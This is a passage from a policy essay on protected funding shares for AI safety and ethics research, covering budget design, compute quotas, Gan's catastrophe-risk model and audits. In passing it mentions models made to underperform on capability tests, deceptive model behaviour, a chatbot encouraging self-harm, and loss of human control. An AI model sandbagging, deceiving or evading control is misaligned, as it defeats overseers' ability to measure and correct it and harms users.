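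Open competition would also give safety researchers a reason to want officials to exclude ethics, because safety would then gain $20 million. Under the other rules, it would gain nothing from the exclusion. This makes it less likely that a shared budget would turn the two fields into allies.

Conversely, a government that considered extinction too speculative to study could give the whole open budget to ethics. With only 100 ethics proposals to choose from, it would have to fund them all, including the worst.

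A shared budget with a vague name does have the advantage of letting researchers relabel their work. Someone who studies bias in medical AI could call the project reliability testing and apply again. This is harder with two budgets because each is labeled for a specific purpose. But sharing a budget line can also be dangerous. In American nanotechnology funding, social research lost its place in the published accounts when officials dropped the line it shared with education.

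A shared budget is also easier to abolish in a single vote. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* similarly argues that a dominant philanthropic funder is a "single point of failure", and gives the example of the collapse of the FTX Foundation, the charity of a failed cryptocurrency exchange. Still, two budget lines controlled by the same minister are much less independent than two funders.

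### Grants for work that serves both fields

Separate minimums leave a problem for projects that belong to both fields, because reviewers tend to be hard on work that crosses boundaries. Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua examined 18,476 proposals and found that the more disciplines a proposal combined, the less likely it was to be funded, even after they allowed for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution. Some of these proposals may have been worse, but Bammer, discussing their study in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, points out that specialists may be poor judges of how a project combines its parts and suggests that such proposals may need their own kind of review.

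One answer is bridging grants, which pay only for work that serves both fields. Good candidates would be studies of whether defences against misuse make a chatbot refuse more legitimate requests from some ethnic groups than others, and of what happens when many AI systems built on the same components fail together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers that brought the two fields together on the collective safety of AI systems.

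Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in one field can use the other field's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing their own methods or priorities. Of the papers that combined concerns from both fields, they judged that 59 dealt seriously with the other field's positions and 72 only placed its concerns beside their own.

The European Union has a similar difficulty with social research. Officials flag topics in its main research programme as suitable for social scientists and humanities scholars. From 2021 to 2023, the flagged topics received €7.2 billion, about 41 percent of the budget for collaborative research, according to ERA Portal Austria's *New report looks at SSH integration* (2025). In these topics, 88 percent of projects had at least one partner from those disciplines. But such partners made up only 22 percent of all partners, and Science|Business reports that policymakers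 still don't clearly understand what they contribute.

Spending is a better guide than labels. In 2018, under the previous programme, flagged projects had a total budget of €1.9 billion, and partners from the social sciences and humanities received €415 million of it, or 22 percent, according to WBC-RTI.info's *Quality of SSH integration is increasing, monitoring report finds*. Eleven percent of the projects met none of the criteria for properly involving these disciplines.

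The same thing could weaken a minimum for AI ethics. Suppose the agency in the $100 million example counts bridging grants in full towards the ethics minimum. It could spend $25 million on bridging projects and $75 million on safety, and report that it had met the minimum. If only 22 percent of the bridging money paid for ethics work, ethics would get $5.5 million.

The simplest protection is to have each field's committee pay half the cost of a bridging grant from its own money, and count only that half towards its minimum. An ethics committee would then have a good reason to refuse a safety project with an ethics paragraph attached. It would still have a reason to support real joint work, since every dollar it spent would buy two dollars of research. A committee would have reason to contribute if it thought the project did at least half as much good per dollar as its best alternative. Some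 worthwhile projects would fail because only one committee liked them, but applicants could still ask that committee for an ordinary grant.

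## How large should a protected share be, and who should control it?

Proposals for a protected share range from 5 percent to a third, and nobody has derived any of these numbers from an estimate of how much research the problem needs. The wording of the rule and who controls the money probably matter more than the number. A company could use 25 percent of its computing power for safety and still choose every project, hold back embarrassing results and count product testing as research.

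### The numbers on offer

The genome project's 5 percent share was not based on any analysis. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

They describe a third as comparable to what these organisations spend on making AI more capable, so they are arguing for parity. They also argue that bigger models won't solve these problems by themselves, and cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. That is good evidence of neglect, but someone could accept all of it and still think 15 percent was enough.

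The third covers both fields, since their research list includes reducing bias and reflecting the values of the many populations AI will affect. They write that choosing between present and future harms is "not a question of either/or". But they don't say how to divide the third, so a company could spend all of it on safety and still comply.

The proposals from 2026 mostly concern compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government require leading AI companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for improving capabilities, so the plan is as much about slowing AI down as about funding safety. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, which the group thinks is low enough to do no harm even if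 companies effectively spent it all on capabilities.

Larsen and Dean, from the same group, have since proposed limiting capability research to 15 to 20 percent of compute (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by a year. A cap doesn't guarantee any compute for safety research, because a company could use all the freed compute to serve customers. In their example, research that doesn't advance capabilities rises from 4 to 11 percent of compute, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

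*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies devote 25 percent of their compute to safety before their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of AI ability, and a larger share after that. The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of the cost of building a plant.

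The score of 205 comes from comparing disasters. ptd puts the damage from the worst nuclear accident at $700 billion and from the worst AI attack so far at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model scored 169 at the time of that attack, and ptd assumes that every 5 points doubles the danger. Closing the gap would take about seven or eight doublings, which gives a score between 203 and 208.

ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison has another weakness, which is that a plant's builders are mostly buying equipment that engineers already know how to make. The closest equivalent in AI is running monitors and misuse filters, not research into problems that nobody has solved.

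*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that officials set risk thresholds for automated AI research rather than fix a share in advance. If a company crossed a threshold, officials would encourage it to move resources into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. This avoids paying for research that turns out to be unnecessary. But training researchers takes years, so a company that waits for the threshold may have nobody ready to use the money.

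These are shares of different totals, so the table converts them for an imaginary company with 100 units of compute that normally uses 70 of them for research and development. I assume that ptd's 25 percent applies to all compute.

| Rule | Units for safety | Safety as a share of all research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of research, as in genomics | 3.5 | 5% |
| 6 percent of research, Anthropic's estimate for one week in July 2026 | 4.2 | 6% |
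| AI Futures Project, starting minimum | 5 | 7% |
| Bengio and colleagues | 23.3 | 33% |
| ptd | 25 | 36% |
| AI Futures Project, full plan | 25 | 83% |

Safety gets the same amount of compute in the last two rows, but the full plan also cuts capability research from about 65 units to 5. If Anthropic divides its compute like this imaginary company, the starting minimum would add less than one unit to what it already provides, and a 25 percent minimum would add almost 21.

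### Gan's model of a company's compute

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has made the most explicit calculation of what a larger safety share might achieve. Gan's model follows one company from when its AI fully automates coding to when that AI outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed, this takes 18 months.

The company divides its compute into a share *x* for capability research, *s* for safety research and *i* for customers:

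*x* + *s* + *i* = 1.

Gan starts with 50, 5 and 45 percent. The total doubles every six months, so even a constant share buys more and more compute.

The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute. Halving its share of compute therefore slows progress by 29 percent at any given moment, but the company finishes only about four months late because compute keeps growing.

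Safety research builds up knowledge. Its speed, compared with the speed at a 5 percent share, is

½ + ½ √(*s*/0.05).

The first half represents what the company learns without dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The second half has diminishing returns. If the company raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent, it uses five times as much compute for safety but learns only 62 percent faster.

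The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Some of the danger builds up with every month that a capable model is in use, and some comes from each step to a stronger model. A stock of safety knowledge *S* reduces both by multiplying them by e^(−*S*). If *H* is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*).

A regulator then chooses the shares that minimize *P*. In the main results, customers can lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no stage of progress can arrive more than a year late. The table shows what happens when all the extra safety compute comes from customers.

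| Rule | Safety share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | over a third at first, falling to 5% halfway through | 51.0% |

When Gan starts from a 25 percent probability, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to 14 percent. *H* falls by about half in both cases, so the two results are the same finding applied to different starting guesses.

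The model's result depends mostly on those guesses. The AI Futures Project's staff offered the 75 percent "for the sake of example" and guessed that good regulation could reduce it to around 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Gan therefore assumes from the start that a year of ordinary safety research would do a great deal of good, and anyone who doubts this has little reason to believe the fall to 51 percent.

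Gan's results on constant shares are more useful for writing a rule. A regulator who fixes the shares before knowing how well safety research works does almost as well as one who knows, provided that the research doesn't also make AI more capable. At the 11.5 percent limit, the difference is at most 0.15 percentage points in the ten cases without this side effect. When safety research does make AI more capable, the difference can reach 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end. This happens because the rule turns out to be less burdensome than expected, so the regulator could have required more safety.

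But both regulators in that comparison have to use constant shares, which still leave the risk almost 7 points higher than the twelve-stage rule does. In the model, it is better to do safety research early because its results protect everything that follows, and because the company has less compute then, so customers give up less.

The AI Futures Project would start with a small share and increase it, and ptd also wants the share to rise with capability. The AI Futures Project's best argument for concentrating effort late is that smarter AI systems will be able to help with alignment. Gan's baseline leaves this out, because it assumes that AI speeds up capability research tenfold by the end of the period but makes safety research no more productive. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive before its compute could grow relative to customers'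 compute. That may well happen if AI can speed up capability research tenfold, so the case for spending early is weaker than the table suggests.

Gan mainly asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. At the starting shares, taking it from customers does less harm, because slowing capability research also delays the better service they would eventually get. Once capability research's share exceeds about 64 percent, taking it from research does less harm. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that 73 percent includes free users and internal work, so the share for research alone could be below 64 percent.

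The model does not include AI ethics research. Loss of control is the only harm in it, and every service a customer receives counts as a benefit, even when a chatbot encourages a teenage customer to self-harm. A regulator who relied on the model alone would give ethics research no money.

### Writing the rule

The size of a protected share depends on its base as well as its percentage. The genome institute applies its 5 percent to outside research, not its whole budget, while OpenAI applied its 20 percent to the compute it had secured by July 2023. For an AI company, the safest base is all the compute it uses in the same period, including rented chips. A narrower base would let the company move capability research to compute the rule didn't cover.

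Whether to reserve money or compute depends on the field. The Superalignment team had salaries but couldn't get enough chips, so a budget in dollars alone would not have helped it. But compute is a poor measure of effort. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model. Ethics research needs even less. Someone studying how managers use a hiring system needs interviews, company records and a salary, and could do excellent work with almost no compute. A rule that reserves only compute would therefore protect safety research but do little for ethics research.

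Watson's promised ethics budget was secure only once Congress wrote it into law. Today's voluntary agreements don't even promise a protected share. Under a White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls, but Gan notes that it reserves no compute for safety research. A law would also address the complaint that a company that gives up chips falls behind its rivals, at least those in the same country.

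Protected funding should grow with the company. OpenAI pledged a fixed stock of compute, which shrank as a proportion of its total, whereas ELSI's money rose with the genome institute's budget. Funding tied to a budget also falls with it, so a rule could set a minimum in dollars. Raising the percentage automatically is harder, because a trigger such as ptd's score of 205 gives companies a reason to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project expects that some might deliberately make their models underperform.

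Outsiders should choose at least some of the projects. Francis Collins vetoed the anthology on behavioural genetics even though ethics research had its full share of the budget. University grantees did better because reviewers outside the institute scored their proposals. A company could have a similar panel, with members it can't dismiss, allocate part of its safety compute and most of its ethics money.

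Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru was about who could approve a paper. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish all results and code from the reserved compute, apart from approved exceptions such as details of a model's design. Safety researchers who wanted to keep more secret would have to persuade an outside auditor. The group's main aim is to stop cheating, because a company that secretly used the compute to improve its products would have to share the improvement with its competitors. The rule would also make it much harder to suppress an unfavorable result. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to the models people use.

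Someone has to check the figures. In nanotechnology, an outside count of one year's hazard research came to less than a third of what officials had claimed. For AI, Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors have to confirm that a company uses its visible compute as it says and has no hidden compute.

Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job, classify it as capability or other work, and publish the totals about every two weeks. Each report would describe perhaps thirty projects labelled as non-capability, chosen at random but weighted toward larger ones, so that outsiders could judge whether the labels were fair. Companies would first publish the totals in the safety framework that California law requires, and later in financial reports, where a false statement has more serious consequences.

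Larsen and Dean expect an error of about 6 percent if companies try hard to cheat, even with extra checks. If that means 6 percent of all compute, an audit couldn't reliably confirm that a company met a 5 percent minimum, but it could confirm that a company was well short of 25 percent.

The auditors also need to be more independent of the company than the genome project's evaluators were of Collins, who helped choose them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require outside evaluators inside AI companies, but it would be better if the companies didn't pick these evaluators or pay them directly.

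### Who should hold the money?

Three bodies could plausibly control the protected share: the company itself, a public research agency, or an independent fund financed by a levy on AI companies.

| | Company | Public agency | Levy fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Best, including unreleased models and large amounts of compute | Poor, unless the law makes companies cooperate | Poor, unless the law makes companies cooperate |
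| Independence | Managers can overrule researchers | Good from companies, weak from ministers | Good from both, if neither controls the board |
| Durability | Ends when managers change their minds, unless the law sets a minimum | Depends on each year's budget, unless the law sets a minimum | Lasts as long as the levy, but income falls if the industry shrinks |

None of the earlier programmes relied on a levy, so the last column is partly guesswork.

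The argument for keeping money in companies is strongest for safety research on models that outsiders cannot use. If a company's newest model behaves deceptively, its own staff can investigate months before a university could. A legal minimum would better protect their access to compute, but it would not let them publish or criticise the company freely.

*The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that companies have a financial reason to play down risks and to prefer solutions that suit them. It adds that they favour research that uses their large models, and neglect alignment theory and close study of how small models work. A $10 million industry fund, for example, went mainly to testing models for dangerous behaviour. The writers are grantmakers asking for support, but they report that companies later adopted some methods that outsiders developed.

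A public agency could start soonest because it already has staff, reviewers and a legal basis, but it is exposed to politics. American officials cancelled grants on misinformation in 2025, and a British minister removed bias from his AI institute's remit by letter. The ELSI law protects the amount of money but not the choice of questions, and a similar law for AI would have the same limitation.

A fund paid for by a levy would separate researchers from company managers, much as the British genomics centres were separate from genome scientists, but the researchers' income would be more secure. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. According to Gan, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so a 1 percent levy on that spending would have raised about $56 million from one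 company. Since every company would pay the same rate, none would lose much ground to its competitors.

The levy would have to come with a right of access to companies' models. Otherwise the fund's researchers would still need a company's permission to study them, and a company could refuse its harshest critics. Companies could also pay part of the levy in compute. The AI Futures Project similarly suggests letting companies meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

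A fund like this would have an awkward financial interest in the industry's growth, because its income would fall if its researchers advised companies to slow down and they did. The fund could reduce this problem by saving part of its income in good years, so that no grant depended on next year's chip sales.

A levy fund seems the best way to pay for ethics research and for safety researchers who criticise companies. Ethics research benefits less than safety research from access to unreleased models, and company control harms it more. For safety work that needs those models, a legal minimum for spending inside companies makes more sense, with outsiders choosing some of the projects. Until a government creates a levy, a public agency with a minimum budget fixed in law is a more realistic source of money for ethics research and critical safety researchers.

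### Does a fixed share reward spending over results?

A company can meet a compute quota without learning much. If the law requires 25 percent of compute, the easiest way to comply is to run a few enormous experiments. A researcher who finds an elegant solution on a small model adds almost nothing to the total. A quota set in money can be wasted too, but it at least lets a manager hire a theorist instead of buying more compute.

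The AI Futures Project prefers to regulate risk directly. Several independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep that risk below a limit, such as 1 percent a month. A company could meet the limit by using a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. Neither step would count toward a compute minimum.

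This would be better if anyone could estimate the risk well. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so the assessors would rely heavily on judgment, and companies would press them for lower risk estimates. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and adds that a hostile government could use a vague risk assessment to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares apply equally to everyone and are easier to check.

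A risk limit also gives companies little reason to pay for research that might help in five years, because it rewards them for being safe this month. The AI Futures Project concedes this too. Ethics research has a related problem, because a regulator can limit a hiring system's errors only after someone has paid to discover how to measure them. ELSI's work on gene patents took 23 years to reach a Supreme Court ruling, and a funder that wanted results within three years would have stopped it.

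So a protected share is useful for long-term research, but it needs safeguards against waste. Unspent money could carry over to the next year so that nobody has to fund weak proposals at the end of the year. The genome law's minimum can lapse for a year for a similar reason. A government could also start with a low share, as the AI Futures Project suggests, and raise it only if outside reviewers find that the first few years produced worthwhile research. Those reviewers should read the research itself, because a count of papers would be as easy to inflate as a count of chips.
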